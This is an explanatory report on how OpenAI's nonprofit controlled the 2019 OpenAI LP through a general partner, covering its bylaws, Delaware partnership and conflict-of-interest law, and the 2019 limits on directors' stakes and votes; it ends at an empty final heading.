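# How OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the 2019 OpenAI LP: the general partner, the limits on directors' stakes, and the board's power in 2023

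## The nonprofit and its bylaws before the partnership

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI Inc. In March 2019 its leaders added a for-profit business, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the partnership by controlling its general partner, a separate company with the power to manage it. OpenAI adopted two rules to keep the nonprofit's directors from putting investors first. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job five days later. In October 2025 the for-profit company was replaced by OpenAI Group PBC, a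 public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

The nonprofit controlled the partnership, and a small board of directors controlled the nonprofit. The directors held their seats under two documents that predated the partnership, a certificate of incorporation from December 2015 and bylaws from January 2016.

### The legal terms

A nonprofit corporation serves a purpose and has no owners. Nobody holds shares in it or may take its surplus as profit. OpenAI Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits. Most Delaware nonprofits are "nonstock corporations", which have members instead of shareholders, according to Proskauer's law firm note *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not-for-Profit Corporations* (2011). The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* applies to them too. With a list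 of exceptions, "stockholders" in the statute means "members" when the corporation has no stock.

A member of a Delaware nonprofit has a say in who sits on the board but has no property interest in the corporation. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher (2011), in *New Day for Nonstock Corporations*, explain that the corporation may not pay distributions to its members or buy back their memberships. Both are lawyers at a firm that helped draft the 2010 legislation on the subject.

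The board of directors manages the corporation or supervises those who do. Officers, such as the president and the treasurer, run it day to day under the board. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Directors of a business owe it, roughly, to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose. Recusal means that a director withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest.

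A charity has no shareholders to enforce the duty, so that job falls to the state attorney general. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, states that OpenAI's directors owe a special duty to the public. It says two officials can enforce that duty, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and the attorney general of California, where it holds its charitable assets. The signatories were campaigning against a later restructuring, but this part of their case is hardly controversial. OpenAI had registered with the California attorney general's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017. An attorney general supervises from a distance, though, and neither official had a vote on who sat on OpenAI's board.

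A limited partnership is a business with two kinds of partner. The general partner manages it and can bind it to contracts. Limited partners share in the returns but do not manage the business, and they normally risk no more than they put in. In OpenAI LP, the limited partners were investors and employees.

### The certificate of December 2015

A corporation comes into existence when its founders file a certificate of incorporation with the state. OpenAI's dates from 8 December 2015 and has eight short articles. Anyone can read the certificate and the bylaws because OpenAI attached both to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with the California registry.

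In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders chose a public charity because they thought it the most effective vehicle for ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI uses the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The 2015 certificate is much more modest and mentions neither AGI nor safety. Its specific purpose is to pay for research on artificial intelligence and for developing and distributing the technology. The founders added that the public would benefit from the results and that OpenAI would try to release them as open source "when applicable".

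OpenAI added the familiar mission to the certificate later. Not for Private Gain quotes an amended version from April 2020, in which the purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The older, looser wording may therefore still have been in force when the partnership began operating in 2019. The difference matters considerably for a director trying to work out what the fiduciary duty required, because a duty to fund AI research gives little guidance on when to hold a product back.

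The clauses on money are much stricter. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Its property is irrevocably dedicated to the charitable purpose, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer, a member or any other private person. If it dissolves, any assets left after debts must go to another tax-exempt organization or to a government for a public purpose. These clauses rule out a share of the profits but not pay for work, and the bylaws provide for reasonable directors' fees and for executive compensation that the board finds "just and reasonable". The Internal Revenue Service recognized OpenAI as a tax-exempt public charity on 3 November 2016, effective from the date of incorporation.

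The certificate also rules out capital stock, so the nonprofit had no shares to sell to investors. It could take donations and borrow. These restrictions applied only to the nonprofit itself, so a separate company under its control could promise returns to outsiders. OpenAI's leaders set up such a company in 2019.

### The bylaws of January 2016

Bylaws are a corporation's internal rules. OpenAI's took effect on 4 January 2016 and fill eleven pages, most of them standard. The important provision, in the second article, makes the current directors the corporation's members. A person becomes a member when elected to the board and stops being one as soon as they leave it for any reason.

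So the directors elect the board themselves. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher give a clause making the directors the members as an ordinary example of a membership condition, and charities whose directors choose their own successors are common. OpenAI was unusual because such a board would later control OpenAI LP.

The same people could act in two capacities, and the rules differed sharply between them.

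| | Directors acting as members | Directors acting as the board |
|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove directors, set their number | Yes, exclusively | No |
| Amend the bylaws | Yes, exclusively | No |
| Appoint and remove officers | No | Yes |
| Decide at a meeting | Majority of those present, after notice to all | Majority of those present, after notice to all |
| Decide in writing, without a meeting | Signatures of a majority of all members, no prior notice | Signatures of every director |

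Members elect directors every year, but a director stays in office until a successor takes over, even if an election is missed. Members can also remove any director at any time "with or without cause". Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets the same default for corporations generally. The bylaws let the board as such remove a director only "if and to the extent permitted" in the certificate, and the 2015 certificate doesn't permit this, so removal is left to the members.

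They could do it by written consent, a document that the members sign in place of holding a vote. It takes effect once enough of them have signed to carry the decision at a meeting with everyone present. Nobody has to tell the other members beforehand, but the Delaware Code requires the corporation to notify them promptly afterward.

Acting as the board was slower. The president or any two directors could call a special meeting with at least 48 hours' notice to each director in person, by telephone or electronically, or four days' notice by first-class mail. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but not the agenda. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present decided. With seven directors in office, four could hold a valid meeting and three of them could approve a decision. Acting without a meeting required all seven to sign, so any one director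 could block a written decision by declining.

Together, the two procedures remove most of the protection for a minority of directors. Suppose that four of seven directors want to dismiss the president, who is also a director and has two allies on the board. If the four act as the board, they must call a meeting and give the other three two days' notice. They cannot act in writing, because that requires every director's signature and the other three will refuse. If they act as members, their four signatures are enough to remove the other three from the board without notice. The three also lose their memberships immediately, so they cannot vote to reverse the decision. The four are then the entire board and can dismiss the president in writing the same afternoon.

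Each rule is conventional on its own. The effect, which may not have been intended, comes from giving both sets of powers to the same few people, and it is stronger on a very small board. The 2017 registration form names only three directors: Altman, Elon Musk (the Tesla chief executive and an OpenAI co-founder) and Christopher Clark, who was also president. Any two of them could have removed the third by signing a page.

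In *Rainbow Mountain, Inc. v. Begeman*, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2025) upheld a similar removal after a trial. The corporation was a family nonprofit that held 97.6 acres of land in Virginia. In May 2017, nine of its fourteen voting members signed a written consent that removed all nine directors without cause and named a new board. The corporation's lawyer rejected the document. One objection was that the directors had not had a chance to speak at a meeting, a right the bylaws gave them. The court held that the consent had validly replaced the board, so a vote by several of the ousted directors two months later to expel one of the signers had no effect.

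OpenAI's 2016 bylaws do not even contain the right to a hearing that the family's lawyer relied on. The Virginia case is only partly comparable, because the voting members there were an extended family, not just the directors. The ruling also came too late to guide anyone in 2023. Delaware law also limits such powers. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher cite the state Supreme Court's principle that an inequitable act does not become permissible merely because it is legally possible. A director who used the written consent for personal advantage could expect a challenge on that ground, even if the bylaws allowed it.

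Officers have less security than directors under these bylaws. The board elects them annually and they serve "at the pleasure of the Board", which can remove any of them with or without cause. The only qualification is any rights they have under an employment contract, which usually support a claim for money rather than for the job. The president is the chief executive, presides at board meetings and runs the business "subject to control of the Board". If the chief executive is also a director, the board can remove them as chief executive, but only the members can remove them as a director. Both powers were used against Altman in November 2023. The bylaws also cover transactions in which a director has a financial interest, which became a far more pressing subject once there was a partnership to hold stakes in.

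No one outside the board had a vote on any of this. Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace directors whose decisions they dislike. OpenAI's donors and employees had no such power, and neither did the investors who came in after 2019, because they bought into the partnership rather than the nonprofit. *Non-profit motives*, a press article on the events of November 2023, describes the board as "answerable only to itself" and says it was designed this way so that directors who don't owe their seats to investors can refuse an investor who wants quick profits. That is an advantage for a charity with a commercial arm. But when the directors make a mistake or fall out, only they can put it right, unless someone sues or an attorney general intervenes. The majority can also end a dispute by removing the minority.

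### A clause against members, and an eighth director

The certificate and the bylaws contradict each other on whether the corporation has members. The seventh article of the certificate provides that the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws OpenAI adopted less than a month later include two articles on members and their rights.

The Delaware Code allows bylaws to contain any provision "not inconsistent with law or with the certificate of incorporation", and Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher confirm that the certificate controls in a conflict. On that rule alone, the membership articles would be invalid. But the certificate must itself comply with the statute, which since August 2010, five years before OpenAI existed, has provided that nonstock corporations "shall have members". Before that change, according to Proskauer, Delaware's Division of Corporations accepted nonprofits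 whose bylaws declared that they had no members. OpenAI's seventh article looks like a leftover from that practice, perhaps copied from an old form.

The legislature anticipated this kind of mistake and limited its consequences. A failure to have members does not undo "otherwise valid corporate acts" or dissolve the corporation. If neither the certificate nor the bylaws identify the members, the law treats whoever is entitled to vote for the directors as members. The definition in OpenAI's bylaws may survive because the certificate cannot override the statute, in which case the directors are the members. If the definition falls, the statutory default applies, and the directors are most likely the members anyway.

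A court could also read the seventh article literally and hold that OpenAI had no members. The directors could then act only as a board. A majority could no longer act in writing, and the board would have no clear power to remove a director, since the certificate gave it none. It is doubtful that the saving clause would help, because a removal by members who do not exist is hard to call an "otherwise valid" act. This reading would probably lose, because it fits badly with a statute that requires members, but none of these authorities is a ruling on OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI had also amended the certificate by April 2020, which may have removed the contradiction.

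The other discrepancy is in the number of directors. The 2016 bylaws cap the board at seven and let the members set the exact number within that limit. When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it listed eight directors. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) reports nine voting directors. The members most likely raised the cap between January 2016 and March 2019. OpenAI may instead have exceeded its own limit, but that would be a strange oversight for a company then taking legal advice on a new structure.

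No later version of the bylaws appears to be public. OpenAI's tax return for 2021 has only the words "Documents available upon request" in the space for public access to governing documents. Any statement about what the bylaws allowed in 2023 is therefore somewhat uncertain, because an amendment that changed the size of the board could have changed other things too. *Non-profit motives* provides the best evidence of continuity. It reports that a majority of directors could still add or remove board members in November 2023, which matches the 2016 text. But the article may have relied on that text, which was the version in circulation, so it may not be independent confirmation.

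The bylaws would not have been hard to amend. Only the members could do so, but the members were the directors, so a majority of them could change the rules for their own election by signing the same kind of document used to remove a fellow director.

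## 2018 to 2019: control through the general partner

The directors of the nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., could elect and remove one another, but by 2018 they also needed control over a company that investors would fund. OpenAI set up a limited partnership, which the nonprofit controlled through the general partner rather than by owning most of the shares, as a parent company usually does.

### The dispute over control and the 2018 term sheet

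OpenAI's founders had already argued about who would run a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025), in counterclaims against Musk in federal court, alleges that in 2017 he demanded to be chief executive, own most of the equity and control most of the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". That September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, refused. Sutskever objected by email to any arrangement in which Musk "could become a dictator". This is one party's account, with quotations chosen by its lawyers, but it suggests why a company controlled by its largest shareholder had lost its appeal.

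Musk left the board in February 2018, so he had no vote when the directors approved the partnership. Altman still kept him informed, and during 2018 sent him a term sheet of about four pages summarizing the proposed terms. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer at the trial of his lawsuit, Musk admitted that he had not read the whole document, according to *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026), a live report on the hearing. He repeated that he accepted the idea of a nonprofit with a capped for-profit arm, in which investors' returns stop at an agreed multiple of their investment. He also conceded that no lawyer had set conditions on his donations, according to another report from the trial, *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet*.

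The term sheet is weak evidence of how control would work, because the questioning covered the cap and Musk's failure to object, not who would manage the company. It does show that Musk had a chance to oppose the plan in 2018 and, by his own testimony, did not. OpenAI says he also turned down equity in the new company.

### From the board to the partnership

OpenAI formed the partnership on 19 September 2018, almost six months before announcing it. Its original name was SummerSafe, L.P., according to Musk's complaint, as reproduced in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk's Lawsuit Unveils OpenAI's Complex Corporate Network*.

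According to OpenAI's tax return for 2020, OpenAI Inc. directly controlled OpenAI GP, a limited liability company it wholly owned, and OpenAI GP directly controlled OpenAI LP. *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), a schedule to OpenAI's return for the following year, lists the same relationships.

If the directors wanted to stop the partnership from releasing a model, they would vote at an OpenAI Inc. board meeting. OpenAI Inc. would then direct OpenAI GP, which it wholly owned, to act. OpenAI GP would use its authority as general partner to instruct the partnership's officers. The investors would have no vote at any of these stages unless they had bargained for a say.

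The March 2019 announcement describes a shorter chain. OpenAI (2019) explained that "general partner" in its paperwork meant the nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., and did not mention OpenAI GP. This was probably a simplification. The tax returns list OpenAI GP as a "disregarded entity", which means that it and its sole owner count as one taxpayer for federal income tax. In that sense, OpenAI Inc. was the partner. Alternatively, OpenAI Inc. may have held the role itself at first and handed it to OpenAI GP before the end of 2020.

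A limited partnership needs a general partner from its first day, so if OpenAI GP always held that role, it existed by 19 September 2018. The tax return is firm evidence only for 2020. The earlier date seems more likely because lawyers who set up limited partnerships routinely use a limited liability company as general partner, but this is an inference.

Using a limited liability company as the general partner, instead of the nonprofit itself, made little difference to control. A sole owner can direct its company and replace the people who run it, so the same directors had final authority either way. The choice mattered much more for debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. General Partners*, a general partner is liable to outsiders for what the partnership owes, although creditors must usually exhaust the partnership's assets first. OpenAI Inc. had net assets of about $21 million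 at the end of 2020, while the partnership expected to need billions of dollars. If the nonprofit had been the general partner itself, one large unpaid bill could have used up all its assets. A limited liability company in between normally limits the loss to what that company owns.

### What Delaware law gives each kind of partner

By default, a general partner has the same powers as a partner in an ordinary partnership. The Delaware Code also allows someone to become the sole general partner without contributing money or taking a share of the returns, unless the partnership agreement forbids it. This suited a charity that wanted to control a very expensive business. Limited partners can remove a general partner only if the agreement lets them. Otherwise it stays until it withdraws or an event such as bankruptcy or dissolution ends its role.

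A general partner can delegate any or all of its powers, including to the partnership's own officers and employees, and remain general partner. Altman and the other managers could therefore run OpenAI LP day to day while the nonprofit kept final authority. Under the current statute, a general partner can make a delegation irrevocable in the document granting it, unless the partnership agreement provides otherwise. It could therefore give up its powers permanently while remaining general partner, but nothing suggests that OpenAI GP did this.

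Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter III. Limited Partners*, limited partners vote only where the statute or the partnership agreement gives them a vote, or where the general partner chooses to ask them. The agreement can deny them votes altogether. It can also allow amendments without their approval, but if it has no amendment procedure, every partner must normally consent to a change.

Under Delaware law, a limited partner who "participates in the control of the business" is liable for the partnership's debts only to people who dealt with the partnership in the reasonable belief, based on that partner's conduct, that the partner was a general partner. This is much milder than the common warning that limited partners lose their protection from those debts if they take part in management. The law also lists many activities that don't count as participating in control, including working for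 the partnership, advising the general partner, serving as a director of the general partner, and voting on asset sales, conflicts of interest or the general partner's removal.

Under this section, an investor could press Altman every day to launch a product without risking liability. But an investor who negotiated a lease for the partnership might have to pay the rent if their behavior led the landlord to believe they were the general partner.

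OpenAI's investors stayed out of management mainly because they had no right to manage, and less because they feared liability. The statute's list of safe activities creates no powers, and an investor who wants a vote has to get it by contract.

The default rules on duties would have suited OpenAI less well. A general partner ordinarily owes fiduciary duties to the partnership and the limited partners, and limited partners in a business usually want a return. OpenAI GP's owner was a charity that might want to hold back a profitable product. Delaware's policy, stated in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XI. Miscellaneous*, is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Under the Delaware Code's *6 DE Code § 17-1101* (2019), the partnership agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate a partner's duties, including fiduciary duties. It cannot eliminate the implied covenant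 of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from arbitrarily depriving the other of what they bargained for, though Delaware courts apply that covenant sparingly.

### What OpenAI wrote into its paperwork

OpenAI used this freedom to put its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, ahead of financial interests. The announcement describes advancing the Charter's aims as the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation". All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation took priority, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

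The announcement reproduces the control provision as an image, which OpenAI summarizes by saying that it "specifies that OpenAI Nonprofit retains control". The summary leaves open whether, for example, investors could remove the general partner for fraud or had to consent to certain amendments, since a nonprofit could "retain control" under an agreement with either term. OpenAI's court filing describes the partnership in similarly general terms, as "subject to the control of the OpenAI, Inc. board".

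OpenAI printed a notice in a purple box at the front of its investor and employee documents. The 2019 version evidently used partnership terms, since OpenAI explained underneath it who the "general partner" and "limited partners" were. A later version opens the company agreement of Aestas (2023), an OpenAI affiliate. It puts the duty to the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. It also lets the company reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research and related expenses, with no obligation to the people who hold interests in it.

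OpenAI had a tax reason for these terms as well. In its 2020 tax return, OpenAI reported that it had contributed assets to the partnership and had taken "extensive steps" to safeguard its tax exemption. Among these steps it listed control of the general partner and a requirement that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits for the other participants. Contracts between the partnership and the charity had to be on market terms or better for the charity. Giving up control would therefore have put the exemption at risk, so directors had a good reason to refuse an investor who asked for control.

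All of this rested on a contract, which its parties could change. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's own description of the mission's primacy as "encoded in the operating agreement of the for-profit". Under the default rule, an amendment needs the general partner's consent, so investors could not have weakened the duty by themselves. But the nonprofit's board could have agreed to weaken it, subject to the directors' own duty to the charity. OpenAI left that possibility open in 2019, writing that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

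### A disagreement over cash

Suppose OpenAI LP has $300 million it doesn't immediately need. Investors want $100 million of it paid out to them in cash, and management wants to spend all $300 million on computers.

Decisions about payouts to investors and employees belonged to OpenAI GP, and so to the board of OpenAI Inc. Management could make a recommendation, but the directors didn't have to follow it. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without financial stakes could vote on these payouts, because OpenAI expressly counted them among the decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission.

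Those directors owe their duty to the charity's purpose, so they must decide which use of the money does more for the mission. They would probably side with management, because OpenAI had announced that it needed billions for computing and people, and that it hoped to figure out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". But nothing obliges them to reinvest. They might approve the distribution because it would help attract investors to the next round. They might also refuse both requests and keep the cash if they thought more computers would make the research outpace the safety work.

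If the directors refuse, the investors can keep arguing without incurring liability. They can also request information. The Delaware Code gives limited partners a right to "true and full information" about the state of the business and its finances, for purposes reasonably related to their investment and subject to reasonable standards. The general partner may withhold trade secrets and anything else it believes in good faith would not be in the partnership's interest to disclose. At an AI laboratory, that could include a great deal, such as the research plans for which management wants the computers.

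Investors would find it difficult to sue, because they agreed when they signed that the general partner could put its own purposes ahead of their returns. They would need to show that it breached a specific term, such as a promise of cash at a fixed date, or behaved badly enough to violate the implied covenant. An investor would have a far better case if the general partner skipped it in a distribution, in breach of the agreement, than if the general partner paid nobody. The investors could not remove OpenAI GP unless their agreement gave them that right, and they had no vote over the directors who controlled it. But they could refuse to put in more money, which was a serious threat to a company that expected to need billions.

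### Why new investment did not dilute the nonprofit

In an ordinary startup, the investors might well have won, because they often have enough votes to replace a board that refuses to pay them. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms usually ask for board seats and buy preferred shares with special rights, often including vetoes over major decisions. They frequently end up with a majority of the votes, and through the board they can hire and fire senior management. At NetScaler, a single venture firm eventually owned 60 percent of the company and the founder 3 percent.

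A nonprofit that controlled its company through shares would lose voting power each time the company raised money by selling new shares to investors. Suppose the nonprofit starts with all 1,000,000 shares, each carrying one vote. If the company sells 500,000 new shares to investors, the nonprofit's portion falls to 66.7 percent. If it then sells another 600,000, the nonprofit's portion falls to 47.6 percent, and the investors can outvote it if they act together, even though the nonprofit never sold a share. Giving the nonprofit's shares extra votes can delay or prevent this, but new investors may refuse to invest unless those extra votes are removed.

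A general partner's control does not depend on a percentage stake that shrinks when new investors join. When OpenAI LP admitted a new limited partner, that partner acquired a claim on the returns, and OpenAI GP kept managing the business. On its 2021 tax schedule, for example, OpenAI answered yes to the question about a general or managing partner and left the box for percentage ownership blank.

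Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, therefore brought no automatic voting power over the nonprofit. Six years later, OpenAI GP managed a limited liability company rather than a partnership, but the arrangement was much the same. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) describes a chart in which the nonprofit still wholly owned OpenAI GP, which controlled the for-profit business. Microsoft held a minority economic interest.

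### Investors' contracts and the board's information

An investor could still bargain for power before investing. The Delaware Code lets a partnership agreement give any group of limited partners a vote on any matter, and they can vote to remove a general partner without losing their limited liability. OpenAI was already negotiating the profit cap separately with each limited partner, so investors could ask for other terms in the same talks. They could also seek protection in a separate contract. Microsoft's $1 billion investment came as part of a deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and such a supplier has influence over an AI laboratory even without a vote. The directors might be free to refuse Microsoft's requests, but refusing could still be very expensive.

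The board also had trouble staying informed. According to the 2020 tax return, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the chief operating officer and the general counsel each spent about 10 hours a week on the nonprofit and 30 on its affiliates. The affiliates paid the general counsel's entire reported salary of $305,955 and about 86 percent of the chief operating officer's. Four outside directors worked unpaid for about three hours a week, and the nonprofit had only 11 employees. In 2021 it shared some paid staff with the partnership, as well as facilities at a reported value of almost $3.6 million.

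The directors were supervising a business through people who mostly worked for it. The chief operating officer presented the nonprofit's tax return to the board and reminded directors each year about the conflict-of-interest policy. None of this is improper, and groups of companies often share staff. But an outside director who worked three hours a week had little chance of noticing if management left something out of a report.

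Under the Delaware Code, a general partner that relies in good faith on reports from the partnership's officers is protected from liability to the partners if the reports turn out to be wrong. That makes it safer to rely on officers, but it gives the board no independent way to check what they report. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no written whistleblower policy in 2020. Unless the partnership had its own, an employee who thought management was misleading the directors had no written procedure for telling them.

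## The 2019 rules on directors' stakes and votes

In March 2019, three of the nonprofit's eight directors worked for OpenAI LP, whose employees could share in its returns. A vote to pay cash to the limited partners could therefore also be a vote to pay a director. OpenAI announced two rules to address this conflict of interest at the same time as the partnership.

OpenAI wrote that "only a minority of board members" could "hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time". Whenever the mission and the limited partners' interests "may conflict", only directors who held no stake could vote. OpenAI expressly included every decision to pay out money to investors or employees.

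A director with a stake could therefore keep a seat and vote on ordinary business, such as the nonprofit's grants, but not on a distribution to investors. Each rule would have been weak without the other. Under the stake limit alone, three directors with stakes on a board of eight would have needed only two more votes to approve a payout to themselves. Seven of the eight could have held stakes if the voting exclusion had been the only rule, leaving one director to decide every payout.

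### Seats and votes

The stake limit requires that fewer than half of the directors hold stakes. The directors without stakes, who vote on conflicted matters, are therefore always more than half of the board. They can form a quorum by themselves, and if they all agree, they have a majority of the whole board.

OpenAI did not announce how many votes were needed for a decision involving a conflict of interest. The table gives two possible vote requirements for a board of eight, as in March 2019, and for a board of six, as in November 2023. Both assume that as many directors hold stakes as the limit allows.

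| | Eight directors | Six directors |
|---|---|---|
| Most directors who may hold stakes | 3 | 2 |
| Directors left to vote on a conflicted matter | 5 | 4 |
| Votes needed, if a majority of eligible directors is enough | 3 | 3 |
| Votes needed, if the rule is a majority of directors present and all attend | 5 | 4 |

The 2016 bylaws require a majority of the directors present. If that rule applied, on a board of eight with three stakeholders, all five eligible directors would have to agree if the stakeholders stayed, but only three would have to agree if the stakeholders left. The stakeholders would therefore have an incentive to leave before a vote on a payout, and they could make it harder to cancel a profitable product by staying for that vote. OpenAI may have avoided this problem by counting only eligible directors.

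A board can also break the stake limit without anyone acquiring a stake. If a board of eight has three stakeholders and two directors without stakes leave, three of the remaining six hold stakes, one more than the limit allows. OpenAI did not announce whether a stakeholder would then have to resign, give up the stake, or wait for a new director to join.

### Conflicts under Delaware law and the bylaws

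Delaware courts were once very strict about directors' conflicts. In *Blish*, a 1948 case, the state's Supreme Court held that a director with a personal interest in a proposal did not count toward the quorum for it. In *Kerbs*, four years later, the same court held that a profit-sharing plan lacked a legal majority because only three disinterested directors on a board of eight had approved it. Under that rule, three of five eligible votes would not have been enough on OpenAI's board in March 2019.

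Delaware's legislature adopted section 144 of the General Corporation Law in 1967 to stop courts from cancelling fair contracts because of who had voted for them, as Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler (2008) explain in *Finding Safe Harbor*. The version in force in 2019, headed "Interested directors; quorum", covered a corporation's contracts with its own directors and officers, and with any organization in which one of them had a financial interest or served as a director or officer.

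Under section 144, a court could not cancel such a contract solely because of the conflict if the contract met one of three conditions:

- A majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, knowing the material facts.
- The stockholders approved it in good faith, knowing the material facts.
- It was fair to the corporation.

An interested director could count toward the quorum and could even vote.

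Article VII of OpenAI's 2016 bylaws repeats most of this but leaves out approval by stockholders, which in a nonprofit would mean approval by the members. OpenAI's members were its directors, so having them approve a contract a second time would have added little protection.

The voting exclusion was stricter than Article VII. Suppose the nonprofit plans to buy computing time from OpenAI LP, and three of its eight directors hold stakes in the partnership. Those three and two other directors vote for the contract, and the remaining three vote against it. Under Article VII all eight votes count, so the contract passes by five to three. It lacks the approval of a majority of the five disinterested directors, but the conflict alone does not make it invalid if its terms are fair. If OpenAI treats the purchase as a conflicted decision under the 2019 rule, the three stakeholders cannot vote, and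 the contract fails by two votes to three even if its terms are fair.

The voting exclusion also applied to decisions that the ordinary rules probably did not cover. Section 144 and Article VII apply to the corporation's own contracts, and OpenAI Inc. is not a party when OpenAI LP distributes cash to its limited partners. Rohrbacher and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who leases office space to her company's wholly owned subsidiary. Section 144 does not apply as long as she is not a director or officer of the subsidiary and has no financial interest in it. By the same reasoning, a director with a stake in the partnership could have voted on OpenAI's payouts subject only to a director's general fiduciary duties, because section 144 would not have applied.

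Those duties mattered in any case, because a court could still find that directors had breached them even if a contract satisfied section 144. In *Fliegler v. Lawrence* (1976), the defendants argued that stockholders' approval under section 144 meant they did not have to show that a deal was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the section "merely removes an 'interested director' cloud".

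The legislature has since strengthened the protection considerably. Under amendments that took effect on 25 March 2025, complying with section 144 significantly limits the claims that people can bring against directors, according to *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). OpenAI's directors could not have relied on the amendments in 2019, although the amendments also cover earlier transactions, except in court proceedings already pending on 17 February 2025.

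In other respects Article VII was broader than the 2019 rules. It covered a financial interest in any organization that contracted with the nonprofit, while the 2019 rules covered only stakes in the partnership. It also treated a director as having a conflict if they held a post at the other organization. A director who was chief executive of OpenAI LP but owned none of it would have a conflict under Article VII when the nonprofit signed a contract with the partnership, but the 2019 exclusion would not stop them from voting.

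OpenAI was also fairly lenient about who could sit on the board. When a nonprofit owns a business, investors typically get no board seat because of the conflict of interest, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. A complete ban on directors' stakes would have been simpler to apply, because nobody would have had to work out which votes were conflicted. But it would have forced Brockman and Sutskever to choose between their seats and the equity that OpenAI was using to recruit everyone else. The board could have lost two of the people who best understood OpenAI's research.

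### The board of March 2019

OpenAI listed its directors and some of its investors in the announcement. One investor was the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a director. Whether the board complied with the stake limit therefore depends on what it means to "hold" a stake.

| Director | Position | Units of their own | Interest through a foundation, household or fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Chairman and chief technology officer | Yes | None known |
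| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Very probably | None known |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Small, through a fund |
| Reid Hoffman | Outside director, co-founder of LinkedIn | None known | Yes, through a foundation |
| Holden Karnofsky | Outside director, head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | None known | Possible, through a family member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director, chief executive of Quora | None known | None known |
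| Tasha McCauley | Outside director, technology entrepreneur | None known | None known |
| Shivon Zilis | Outside director, worked at Musk's companies | None known | None known |

On a narrow reading, only units that a director personally owns count as a stake. Brockman held units, and Musk's lawyers later questioned him about his stake, by then $30 billion, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026). Sutskever very probably had units too, because OpenAI described its limited partners as "investors and employees". That would make two directors with stakes, one fewer than the limit allowed on a board of eight.

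On its 2020 tax return, however, OpenAI answered no when asked whether any of the listed officers and directors took part in an equity-based compensation arrangement at the nonprofit or a related organization. Brockman and Sutskever were both on the list. They may have received their units before 2020, or OpenAI may have treated the units as an investment rather than as pay. Brockman's stake turned out to be very valuable, so the answer is weak evidence that the two had no stakes.

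A wide reading also counts stakes held by a director's foundation, household or investment fund. Hoffman is then the third director with a stake, which puts the board exactly at its limit. Karnofsky might be the fourth, because he reportedly had a family tie to an OpenAI employee. On its 2020 return, OpenAI reported no family relationships among its directors, officers and key employees, but the question does not cover ordinary staff. If the relative belonged to Karnofsky's household and held units, four of the eight directors had stakes and the board was in breach, even without counting Altman's indirect interest.

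The choice of reading could matter in Hoffman's case because, on the narrow reading, he could vote on a payout to his own foundation. The best argument for allowing this is that a charitable foundation's money has to go to charity, so the payout would not make Hoffman richer. But people who run a foundation want it to have more to give away, and if Hoffman helped manage its investments, he owed it a duty to look after them. He would then have been voting on a payment from one charity's subsidiary to another charity while having obligations to both charities.

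OpenAI probably intended the narrow reading. In ordinary usage a person does not "hold" what their foundation owns, and the company published Hoffman's connection without comment. Fan and Nguyen record that its website later described the board as majority-independent and explained that independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI". The narrow reading is also much easier to apply, because the partnership could check it against its own list of partners. Under the wide reading, it would have to keep asking directors about their spouses, trusts and funds. But the wide reading fits the purpose of the rule better. If only personal ownership counts, a director can comply by moving units to a spouse and still have the same reason to vote for a payout.

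The federal tax form uses a different test of independence, based on pay and transactions with the organization. OpenAI reported that four of its eight voting directors were independent in 2020, when the same eight people were on the board. The four were most likely Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley, who received no pay. Under the narrow reading of the stake limit, six directors could vote on payouts. OpenAI could therefore claim an independent majority by its own definition while reporting to the tax authorities that only half of the board was independent.

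### Interests the rules did not cover

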